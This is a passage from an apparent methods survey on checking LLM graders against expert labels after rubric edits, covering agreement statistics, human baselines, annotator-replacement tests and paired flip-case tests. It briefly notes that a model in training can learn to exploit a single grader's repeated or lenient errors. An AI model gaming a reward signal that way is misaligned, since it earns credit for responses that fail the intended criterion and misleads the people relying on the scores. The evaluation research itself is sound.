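Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, applied this kind of weighting to estimate how much private grant money given to US universities was for research. Three language models and a rule-based classifier labelled 121,070 short grant descriptions, and people labelled 651 of them. Koomullil grouped the descriptions by the combination of machine labels they received and sampled within each group in proportion to the money involved. Eight sets of machine predictions had given totals between \$12.5 billion and \$15.0 billion. Correcting them with the weighted human labels brought the totals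 within \$0.4 billion of each other.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample, so every response in the log needs some chance of selection. When Koomullil let some selection probabilities fall close to zero, the margins of error were too narrow. Minimal pairs written for the test have no selection probability, so their results should be reported separately.

### Where experts disagree

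One way to find boundary cases is to look for items where graders disagree. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, two language models and two people judged whether answers were correct. The people disagreed on 27% of the items where the models disagreed, 8.4 times the rate on items where the models agreed.

Such disagreements can also point to unclear wording. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether responses followed OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots. The requests forced a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving honest business advice. Each pair of models agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the rules.

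Agreement between graders is limited evidence that a case is easy, because graders can make the same mistake. In Koomullil's sample, all three language models differed from the human reference label on 3.8% of descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. Testing only the cases on which graders disagree would miss these shared errors.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases, each consisting of one response from a medical conversation and one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases.

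A developer therefore cannot collect boundary cases simply by picking the criteria that cause the most disagreement. Automatically predicting from the text which cases would divide physicians also worked poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model using features such as length and wording scored 0.58, and one using text embeddings scored 0.485. Embedding search may find responses on the right topic, but it is unlikely to pick out the contested ones. The study did not test whether disagreement between graders predicts which cases divide physicians.

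Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling or poor quality. The researchers measured quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met". Disagreement was 38.5% where this share was below half, and 1.9% where it was above 94%.

Part of this pattern is mechanical, as Borgohain and Mariathas warn, because the same verdicts determine both the quality score and the disagreement. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, so a disagreement means one "met" and one "not met". If 94% of a response's verdicts are "met", the remaining 6% can produce disagreement on at most 12% of its cases. If half are "met", the physicians could disagree on every case. When the researchers left the case in question out of the quality score, the relationship remained but was much weaker, explaining 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%. Some of the mechanical effect may remain even then.

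A separate analysis avoids this circularity. For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already classified the conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained, if any. Disagreement was 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, 13.4% when the medical question itself was uncertain, and 28.0% when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing. These categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it had some other source.

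Difficult medical questions can stay in a test set, because physicians agreed about them as often as about straightforward ones. A conversation with a missing fact is less useful as it stands, but a developer can turn it into a minimal pair by writing two versions that fill in the fact differently.

The human audit in *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) shows how an overall agreement rate can hide a weak spot. *SciIntBench* tests whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct, using five versions of each request that range from openly improper to harmless. Three people and two graders judged 200 responses to each version. One grader, GPT-5.5, matched the human majority on 90.8% of all responses, but on only 77.7% of those to "covert" requests. These were also the hardest for the people, who were unanimous on 77.2%.

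Concealment alone does not explain why some requests are harder to grade. On the "most covert" requests, the people were unanimous 94.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 matched the majority 96.5% of the time. The two versions with the least human agreement, "covert" and "most overt", often ask for advice or whether something is acceptable. The "overt" and "most covert" versions ask the model to produce something specific, such as a results table. It is probably easier to tell whether a model has written a fraudulent table than whether its advice amounts to help. Developers looking for boundary cases should therefore consider the response as well as the request, and include responses that comply only partly.

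### What a disagreement near the line can show

A grader's disagreement with an expert on a single boundary case often proves little, because experts may be least reliable on such cases. If two experts disagree with each other on a quarter of boundary cases, a grader that disagrees with one of them just as often may be reading the criterion as well as they do.

But careful labelling removes some of this unreliability. A second look reduces lapses of attention, such as the overlooked clauses in the audit for *PolicyShiftGuard*, and the "maybe" option that Guerdan and colleagues recommend lets labellers set aside cases with more than one defensible verdict. Any disagreement that remains probably comes from different readings of the rubric, and the people who wrote it can say which reading they meant.

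When experts disagree about how to apply a rubric, a grader's agreement with most of them is weak evidence that it has read the rubric correctly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that three qualified examiners and 26 language models gave to the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. On ten answers the marking rules were clear, and all the markers gave similar scores. The other five were for a question whose rules did not say how to mark a correct conclusion that omitted the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

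Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers scores at or near those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. The sample is tiny, but if the people who wrote the rules had intended the strict reading, nearly all the models would still have passed when checked against majority-vote labels.

Across many boundary cases, the direction of the disagreements is more informative than any single disagreement. A grader that has misplaced the threshold will err mostly in one direction, whereas random errors should occur in both. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four graders with clinicians on whether 50 responses expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty. Measured against the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. The other three graders also erred mainly towards leniency.

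Some of that imbalance comes from using the stricter clinician as the standard, since almost anyone would look lenient by comparison. The mix of cases also matters, because a grader can be too lenient only on responses that should fail. A test of whether a grader is too lenient or too strict should therefore use labels that the rubric's authors have confirmed, and include similar numbers of responses that should pass and responses that should fail.

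## Measuring agreement with experts before and after an edit

After experts label the gold set under the revised rubric, the developer compares their verdicts with the grader's. An edit complicates the choice of statistic because it often changes the share of responses that should pass. Some common statistics rise or fall with that share even if the grader applies the new rubric as well as it applied the old one.

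### Statistics for pass/fail verdicts

Suppose a grader and an expert judge the same $N$ responses. Both pass $a$ of them, only the grader passes $b$, only the expert passes $c$, and both fail $d$. Raw agreement, the simplest measure in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), is the share of matching verdicts:

$$P_o = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

If 90% of responses deserve to pass, a grader that passes everything scores 90% on this measure. Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts $P_e$, the agreement that would arise by chance if the grader and the expert kept their own pass rates but handed out verdicts at random:

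$$P_e = \frac{(a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)}{N^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for each verdict, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the commoner one:

$$F1_{\text{met}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad F1_{\text{not met}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

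Swapping the two raters leaves macro F1 unchanged, as *LiveMedBench* (2026) points out, so it also works for comparing two experts when neither is the reference. Sensitivity and specificity, by contrast, treat the expert as correct. Sensitivity is the share of true passes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of true fails that it fails:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{d}{b+d}$$

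The table shows how far these statistics can diverge on 100 responses when raw agreement is the same.

| | Grader and expert each pass 90 | Grader and expert each pass 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 84 | 44 |
| Both fail | 4 | 44 |
| Only the grader passes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the expert passes | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |
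| Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 88% |
| Specificity | 40% | 88% |

Kappa is low partly because nearly every response passes, so random verdicts would already match the expert labels on 82 responses, leaving little room to do better. It also reflects a weakness in the grader, which passes six of the ten responses that should fail. In training, those six would earn reward for what the criterion is supposed to discourage.

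But kappa can also change when the grader's error rates don't. Suppose a model apologises in 90% of its refusals, 10% of refused users mention distress, and the two are unrelated. Under the old apology criterion, 90% of refusals should pass. Under the revised one, only 18% should, made up of 9% in which a user who mentions distress gets an apology and 9% in which a user who doesn't mention it gets none. A grader that correctly labels 90% of true passes and 90% of true fails has a raw agreement of 90% under both wordings, but its kappa rises from 0.59 to 0.70 and its macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. A developer who looked only at kappa might conclude that the grader grades more accurately under the revised wording. For the same reason, a fixed target such as a kappa of 0.8 is much harder to reach on a criterion that nearly every response meets.

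*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, describes macro F1 as less sensitive than raw agreement to imbalanced labels. This is true in that a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict, but macro F1 still changes with the pass rate.

Lopsided verdicts are common. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared an automatic scorer with human coders on 29 health web pages. The scorer and the coders agreed 86% of the time on whether a page presented itself as a supplement to medical care, but kappa was only 0.26 because most pages did. They agreed less often, 76% of the time, on whether a page had a credentialed author or institution behind it, but kappa was higher, at 0.50. With only 29 pages, neither kappa is precise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a more extreme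 case from a comparison of safety graders' verdicts. In one harm category the verdicts mostly matched, yet chance-corrected agreement was near zero or even negative. The paper recommends reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

Sensitivity and specificity are probably the most useful measures after an edit. They show which way the grader errs, and they do not depend on the pass rate as long as the passes and the fails are each as hard to judge as before. Agnoli and colleagues also tested a classifier that decides whether a web page supports a statement that cites it. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, with a sensitivity of 76.1% and a specificity of 90.9%, so it was more likely to reject a supported statement than to accept an unsupported one. A grader with the opposite pattern would be riskier in training, because the model could earn reward for responses that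 fail the criterion.

### Separate results for flip and control cases

If the developer computes kappa only on the whole gold set, it can fail to reveal a misreading as easily as raw agreement can. With the apology and distress rates above, a grader that reads "only if" literally has a raw agreement of 99% and a kappa of 0.97. But among users who mention distress, it passes every refusal, including the tenth that contain no apology, so its specificity and kappa on these control cases are both zero.

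On flip cases, where the edit reverses the correct verdict, a grader's accuracy under the old wording shows how it will score if its verdicts do not change. A grader that was correct on 85% of these responses before the edit would be correct on 15% afterwards. Because there are only two possible verdicts, every wrong verdict after the edit is the one the old wording required, so an accuracy of 50% means that the grader gives the old rule's verdict as often as the new one's. If accuracy is 85% both before and after, the grader is probably applying the new rule, and its remaining errors may have an older cause, such as overlooking an apology in a long response.

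On control cases, the developer can compare the grader's verdicts on each response before and after the edit, and count new errors separately from corrected ones. Running the old wording twice shows how many verdicts would have changed without the edit.

Kappa can't measure how well a grader does on a group of flip cases that all have the same correct verdict. This happens when an edit only adds an exception, because every correct verdict that changes goes from "not met" to "met". Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, so kappa is zero however many cases the grader gets right, or undefined if it gets them all right. Accuracy is the right statistic for such a group.

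### Comparison with the experts' own agreement

A macro F1 of 0.7 might be poor on a simple criterion but excellent on one that experts often disagree about. The score is therefore usually compared with the human baseline, which is the level of agreement among experts on the same cases.

Before using HealthBench's criteria to audit the AI summaries in Google's search results, Agnoli and colleagues repeated the benchmark's check of its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' labels. They used a random sample of 3,000 physician-labelled cases. The grader's macro F1 against individual physicians was 0.707, close to the published 0.709, while the physicians' macro F1 against one another was 0.681.

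GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with a physician slightly more than another physician would have. This is encouraging, but the grader is still not as safe as a panel of physicians, whose mistakes vary from one physician to another. A single grader repeats the same mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training.

Measured agreement also depends on the cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, includes a check on 52 of the original English conversations, with 852 physician labels. Graders reached a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against those physicians, below the physicians' own 0.728. The subset is small, and the graders may differ from the one OpenAI tested. But the physicians' own score was 0.681 on the larger sample, so a developer should not reuse a human baseline from other cases, even within the same data set.

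The grader and the experts also need the same reference. In the Japanese data, two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final gold labels, which came from settling their disagreements. A grader that scored 0.80 against the gold labels would seem to beat the physicians' 0.756, although each physician matched the gold labels more closely. (The physicians have an advantage in that comparison, since the gold labels partly reflect their own verdicts.)

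*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between graders and people on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, with three people rating each answer. On a rubric about verifiable features of the task, the correlation between five graders and individual raters averaged 0.418, below the 0.474 between the raters themselves. When the graders were compared with the average of the three raters instead, the correlation rose to 0.519, which would make the graders seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so the average is easier to match. It is fairer to set one rater aside and compare both that person and the grader with the remaining two.

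*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly scores each of three senior physicians against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagree. The grader is acceptable if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. The confidence-interval rule is too generous for a small gold set, because fewer labels produce a wider interval, which is more likely to include the mean.

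*Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a grader as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human mean of 0.801. The graders that qualified scored between 0.781 and 0.816. Unreliable annotators make this test easier to pass, because the permitted range widens as the human kappas spread out.

After an edit, the developer also has to remeasure the human baseline, which is how well the experts agree with one another. Suppose a clarification raises kappa between the grader and the experts from 0.60 to 0.70, but raises kappa among the experts from 0.62 to 0.85. The grader has improved, but it no longer agrees with the experts nearly as well as they agree with one another, evidently because the new wording helped the experts more than it helped the grader.

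### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test that compares a grader with human annotators to determine whether it could replace one of them. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items.

The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each response, it computes the share of the remaining experts whose label matches the grader's, and the share whose label matches that of the expert left out. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the proportion of responses on which the grader does at least as well as expert $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the proportion on which expert $j$ does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both. The grader wins against expert $j$ if a one-sided test at the 5% level supports

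$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the grader's lower cost. The test statistic is

$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d_j = \rho_j^h - \rho_j^f$, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the difference on individual responses, and $n$ is the number of responses. A strongly negative value favours the grader. The researchers then correct for running several tests at once, and the grader passes if it wins against at least half the experts.

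The result depends heavily on the allowance $\varepsilon$. Suppose that on 100 responses the grader and expert $j$ match the others equally well in 80 cases, the grader does better in 8 and the expert does better in 12. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.92. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which Calderon and colleagues suggest for experts because their labels are expensive, $t_j$ is about −3.6 and the grader wins easily, but with $\varepsilon = 0$ it does not win. In their experiments, nearly every model passed nearly everywhere when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. A developer who plans to train on the verdicts should probably choose a smaller allowance than one who only wants to save on labelling, because errors in the reward also affect the trained model.

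Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5, or on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot conversations. Adding four labelled examples improved nearly all the models they tested this way, and two of them then passed on SummEval.

The test also showed a weakness on SummEval. The experts gave summaries the top score for consistency with their source 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, gave similarly lopsided scores and did at least as well as an expert on 87% of items. The other models gave the top score far less often and managed this on only about 45%. Yet across all four aspects of quality, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. A grader that hardly distinguishes good responses from bad can therefore do well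 on the test when almost all responses deserve the same score. The researchers suggest giving rarer labels more weight.

A grader can also pass the test when it and the experts misread the rubric in the same way. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for cases with only one trusted expert, which compares how well the grader and less qualified annotators match that expert's labels. This variant suits a rubric edit well if someone who wrote the rubric serves as the trusted expert and the labelling experts take the role of the less qualified annotators.

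The original test needs the same people to label every response. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, then replaces one of the labels with the grader's. It compares agreement with and without the replacement, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

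Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it also works with more than two raters, missing labels, and ordered scales, where a gap of three points counts as more disagreement than a gap of one.

By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha must be at least 0.56 with the grader's labels included. The grader passes only if at least 95% of the random draws stay within the limit.

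Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough for the test. It requires a gold set with more than two expert labels per response, and a grader can pass even if it disagrees with a minority of experts who read the criterion differently.

### What happened when researchers edited rubrics

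Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how rubric edits changed agreement between people and two graders, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both of which are now old. The graders scored school essays for three assignments (numbered 1, 4 and 6 in the study) and judged how well 250 model outputs followed instructions.

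Each task had a holistic rubric, which asks for one overall score, and an analytic rubric, which breaks quality into parts such as organization and word choice. The researchers cut the 10 to 18 sample essays in the holistic essay rubrics to three, representing high, medium and low scores. For the analytic rubrics, they had the grader judge all the criteria in a single request (the batch version) or each in its own request (the separate version). They also tested an edited version of the analytic rubrics, which used separate requests and added three examples and any available background about the task.

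They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of responses. If $C$ pairs are in the same order for both raters and $D$ are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ count the pairs that only one rater, the grader or the human, scored as equal. Tau is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. To decide whether two rubric versions differed, the researchers resampled the data 1,000 times, recalculated the difference each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as an interval. They called a difference significant if the interval excluded zero, and used wider intervals when they compared three versions.

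Tau suits graders that use a scale more cautiously than people do, because it compares only the order of the scores. For the same reason, it is unsuitable for some edits, such as one that raises the score needed to pass. The correct order stays the same after that edit, so tau cannot show whether the grader applied the new threshold. A grader that marks every essay one point too low can have a perfect tau and still fail many essays that should pass.

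The edited rubrics helped GPT-4o consistently. They significantly raised its agreement with people on all 13 analytic essay criteria compared with separate requests alone. For Llama, they raised agreement on only two criteria, made no significant difference on eight and lowered it on three. All three losses came from assignment 1, a persuasive essay:

| Criterion | GPT-4o, batch | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, batch | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
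|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.455 | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.512 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

Llama started well ahead of GPT-4o on this assignment, so the examples and background may have supplied something that GPT-4o lacked but Llama did not need. Whatever the reason, an edit that helps one grader may not help another.

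Separate requests helped Llama on 11 of the 13 essay criteria. With GPT-4o they helped on six, hurt on four and made no significant difference on three. The effect was much larger for instruction following, where the criteria were yes/no questions about each response. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.464 with separate requests and 0.167 with a batch. For Llama, it was 0.445 and 0.166. In batches, the graders strongly favoured "yes". *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based grading, uses separate requests by default, partly to prevent a grader's impression on one criterion from affecting its verdicts on others. A developer who changes the wording and the request format together won't know which one caused a change in agreement, so the format should stay fixed during a re-validation.

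Reducing the number of sample essays had small effects. GPT-4o's agreement changed significantly on all three assignments, falling from 0.437 to 0.387 on assignment 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on assignment 4, but rising from 0.629 to 0.644 on assignment 6. Llama's agreement changed significantly only on assignment 6, where it also rose. The sample essays for assignments 1 and 4 included explanations of their scores, but those for assignment 6 did not, so the explanations may have mattered more than the number of essays. For instruction following, adding three examples to a holistic rubric that had none raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was significant.

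Agreement also depended heavily on whether the human annotators gave the same score. On the holistic instruction-following rubric without examples, GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 where all three annotators agreed, 0.559 where two did, and 0.220 where all three differed. If a new gold set contains more contested responses than the old one, agreement can therefore fall even if the edit did no harm.

The human scores in this study all came from people who had used the original rubrics. Using those scores is reasonable when an edit adds examples or changes the request format, since neither should change the right answer. If an edit changes the requirement, some of the old labels would be out of date, and comparing graders against them would give misleading results.

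### Whether agreement among graders can replace new labels

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so people who edit a rubric may instead run several graders on the revised wording and treat their agreement as evidence that it is clear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested a procedure that repairs rubrics this way, using 129,770 grading requests to five graders: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

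The experiment used SummEval, USR (a set of chatbot replies that people had rated for qualities such as naturalness), and part of HealthBench. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR rubrics into short clauses, and HealthBench's 34 criteria served as clauses unchanged. The five graders then judged a development set, which showed which clauses they disagreed on most. Opus rewrote each of those clauses once, without seeing any human labels.

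Han and Kim compared six conditions on new cases:

- the original rubric
- an established grading prompt for each data set, or a close adaptation
- a single rewrite of the whole rubric
- the rubric split into clauses
- the split rubric with the contested clauses rewritten
- the split rubric with the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, rewritten in the same way

The random rewrites are an important control because almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement. Before collecting the results, the researchers chose nine main comparisons and decided to count a change in Krippendorff's alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

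On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha among the graders by 0.069 compared with the original rubric (interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 compared with the random rewrites, so the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, did not detectably improve. It changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). The researchers did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so a small change in either direction remains possible.

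Neither of the other data sets met the criterion. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, which was too little to count, and agreement with people barely moved. On HealthBench, alpha fell by 0.012 and macro F1 against the majority of physicians fell by 0.023, a drop that was not significant after correction for the number of tests. (That macro F1 is not comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.707, because individual physicians served as the reference there.)

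Cases affected by an edit need separate figures, as the HealthBench result shows. The procedure changed only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 120 of the 799 test cases. A 20-percentage-point gain in accuracy on those cases would have raised overall accuracy by only 3 points. The null result for HealthBench is therefore weak evidence about how the edits affected grading on those five criteria.

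In all three data sets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after the random rewrites, though every interval included zero. Han and Kim suggest a plausible reason, which is that disagreement among graders can show that a clause has several readings, but not which one the human annotators had in mind. Suppose three of five graders read "only if" literally in the apology criterion and two read it as the developers intended. An editing model might resolve the ambiguity by writing "an apology is optional if the user has mentioned distress and forbidden otherwise". All five graders would then agree with each other but misgrade unapologetic refusals to distressed users.

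Graders can also agree on a wrong verdict when the text is clear. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response consisting only of such questions. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response should fail, but still gave the verdict "met". The negative wording was probably the cause, since it makes it easy to confuse finding a question with meeting the criterion.

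Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar gap without editing any rubrics. On linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.356 between graders and 0.357 between people, but only 0.207 between a grader and a person. For unsupported statements, the figures were 0.349, 0.364 and 0.239. The graders would have seemed as reliable as the people if judged only by their agreement with each other. On the rubric about verifiable features, the correlation between graders and people reached 88% of that between people, compared with 58% for linguistic acceptability and 66% for unsupported statements. Agreement among graders may therefore be better evidence of their reliability on a criterion such as "contains an apology" than on one such as "shows appropriate sympathy".

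Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, report a more favourable result. Their method uses agreement among graders to decide which criteria to keep. If all the graders agree on $n_{\text{agree}}$ of the $n_{\text{total}}$ responses they judge under a criterion, the criterion receives the score

$$\hat q = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

and stays in the rubric only if $\hat q$ reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a criterion on which the graders agree in 9 of 10 cases scores 0.83 and survives, while one with 8 of 10 scores 0.75 and does not. The graders' majority verdict then decides each case under the remaining criteria.

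On JudgmentBench, a collection of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised kappa between the majority verdicts and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. This large gain is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many criteria the filter kept on JudgmentBench. It also elsewhere describes the panel there as a mixture of people and language models, so the verdicts may not be fully independent of the human labels. The filter produced large gains on financial reports too, but those reference labels came from a language model. After filtering, the graders' verdicts on the legal tasks were still systematically more positive than the human labels (55.6% to 62.9% positive, compared with 47.1%).

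The two studies are compatible because Han and Kim rewrote contested criteria, while Chen and colleagues removed them. Removing the criteria that are hardest for graders can raise average agreement with people even if grading on the remaining criteria does not change. A developer who has just edited a criterion usually wants to keep it, and so cannot get this gain. A low $\hat q$ is still a useful warning that the new wording may be ambiguous.

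## Graders that keep applying the old wording

A grader that still applies a criterion's old wording will disagree with the experts on flip cases, but so will a grader that is bad at the task. To tell the two apart, researchers have the grader judge each response twice, under two versions of the rule that require opposite verdicts. They count the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right.

### Scoring verdicts in pairs

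Take a refusal that apologises to a user who has not mentioned distress. It meets the old apology criterion and fails the revised one. A grader can respond in four ways:

| Verdict under old wording | Verdict under revised wording | Pair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | Correct | The grader followed the edit |
| Met | Met | Wrong | It still applies the old rule, or it passes nearly everything |
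| Not met | Not met | Wrong | It fails nearly everything |
| Not met | Met | Wrong | It overlooked the apology |

A grader whose verdict never depends on the rule gets exactly one verdict right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is zero. A coin toss also has an accuracy of 50%, but it gets both verdicts right in a quarter of pairs. In general, if a grader is right in a share $a$ of all its verdicts, its pair score $s$ must satisfy

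$$2a - 1 \le s \le a$$

An accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with any pair score from 50% to 75%.

F1 can overstate a grader's performance even more. If half the responses should fail, a grader that fails everything has an F1 of 67% for the "fail" verdict. An ordinary test set contains only one wording, so it won't reveal that a grader ignores the rubric text if the grader would reach the same verdicts either way.

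### Reversing a criterion or deleting a rule

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether a grader changes its verdict when a criterion is rewritten to mean the opposite. The study used 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama. A third, Mistral-7B, rewrote a criterion for each conversation, and the researchers reviewed the rewrites by hand. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in 16.8% of the pairs of original and rewritten criteria for Gemma's responses and 32.2% of those for Llama's.

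These low figures are weaker evidence than they seem that an old rule persisted. A grader that kept applying the original criterion would have answered "met" twice whenever a response met that criterion. Qwen answered "met" twice in only 0.8% of the Gemma pairs and 3.1% of the Llama pairs. It answered "not met" twice in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs, as a grader that fails nearly everything would.

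Some of the responses that failed under both wordings may have been graded correctly. If a criterion changes from "advises the user to see a doctor" to "advises the user not to see a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors should fail both. The study counted a change of verdict in either direction as a success and had no expert labels to show which verdicts were right.

The grader was also weak when the criterion stayed the same. In a separate test, Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet a criterion and another to break it. Qwen judged both correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the response, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each verdict) was between 80% and 88%. Some of this predictability is legitimate, because some criteria are harder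 to meet than others. But "not" was more common in criteria that Qwen judged unmet, and reversing a criterion often adds a "not". Reversing criteria may therefore have pushed the grader towards "not met" whatever the response contained. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dates from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about current graders.

Deleting a rule avoids the difficulty of writing its exact opposite. The deletion test in *LPG* removed from a list only the rules that an unsafe sample had broken. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply rules supplied by users, did so in only 36%.

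Qwen3-4B's 64% is hard to interpret because its F1 with the full list was only 26.9%, so it was already judging many samples wrongly. DynaGuard is better compared with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, since their F1 scores with the full list were similar (56.6% and 55.1%). All three models did respond to whether there were any rules. When the researchers removed the whole list, F1 fell below 6% because the models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard evidently had trouble detecting which rules were on the list.

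The researchers also put the same rules in three different orders, which should change nothing:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Mean accuracy, reordered | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate model with the rules in their original order, and it lost the most accuracy when the order changed. This sensitivity to order complicates the deletion test, because deleting a rule also moves up every rule below it. Some verdicts may have changed, or failed to change, because of the new positions. A developer can check for this by replacing the deleted rule with an irrelevant one and running the cases again.

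### One image under many policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* includes a larger set of paired cases, PolicyShiftBench, in which models decide whether an image breaks a written policy. The labeling procedure separates what an image shows from what a policy allows. Three vision models first record facts about each image, such as whether it shows exposed nudity or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles each fact. A short program then applies each policy to the facts, so nudity in a medical setting can pass under a medical-education policy and fail under a strict family one.

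Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each category of risk, and the image is unsafe if any of them blocks it. If $a_c(x)$ stands for the recorded facts about image $x$ in category $c$, and $f_{c,p_c}$ is the program for the active policy $p_c$, which returns 1 to block and 0 to pass, the label is

$$y(x) = \max_c f_{c,p_c}\big(a_c(x)\big)$$

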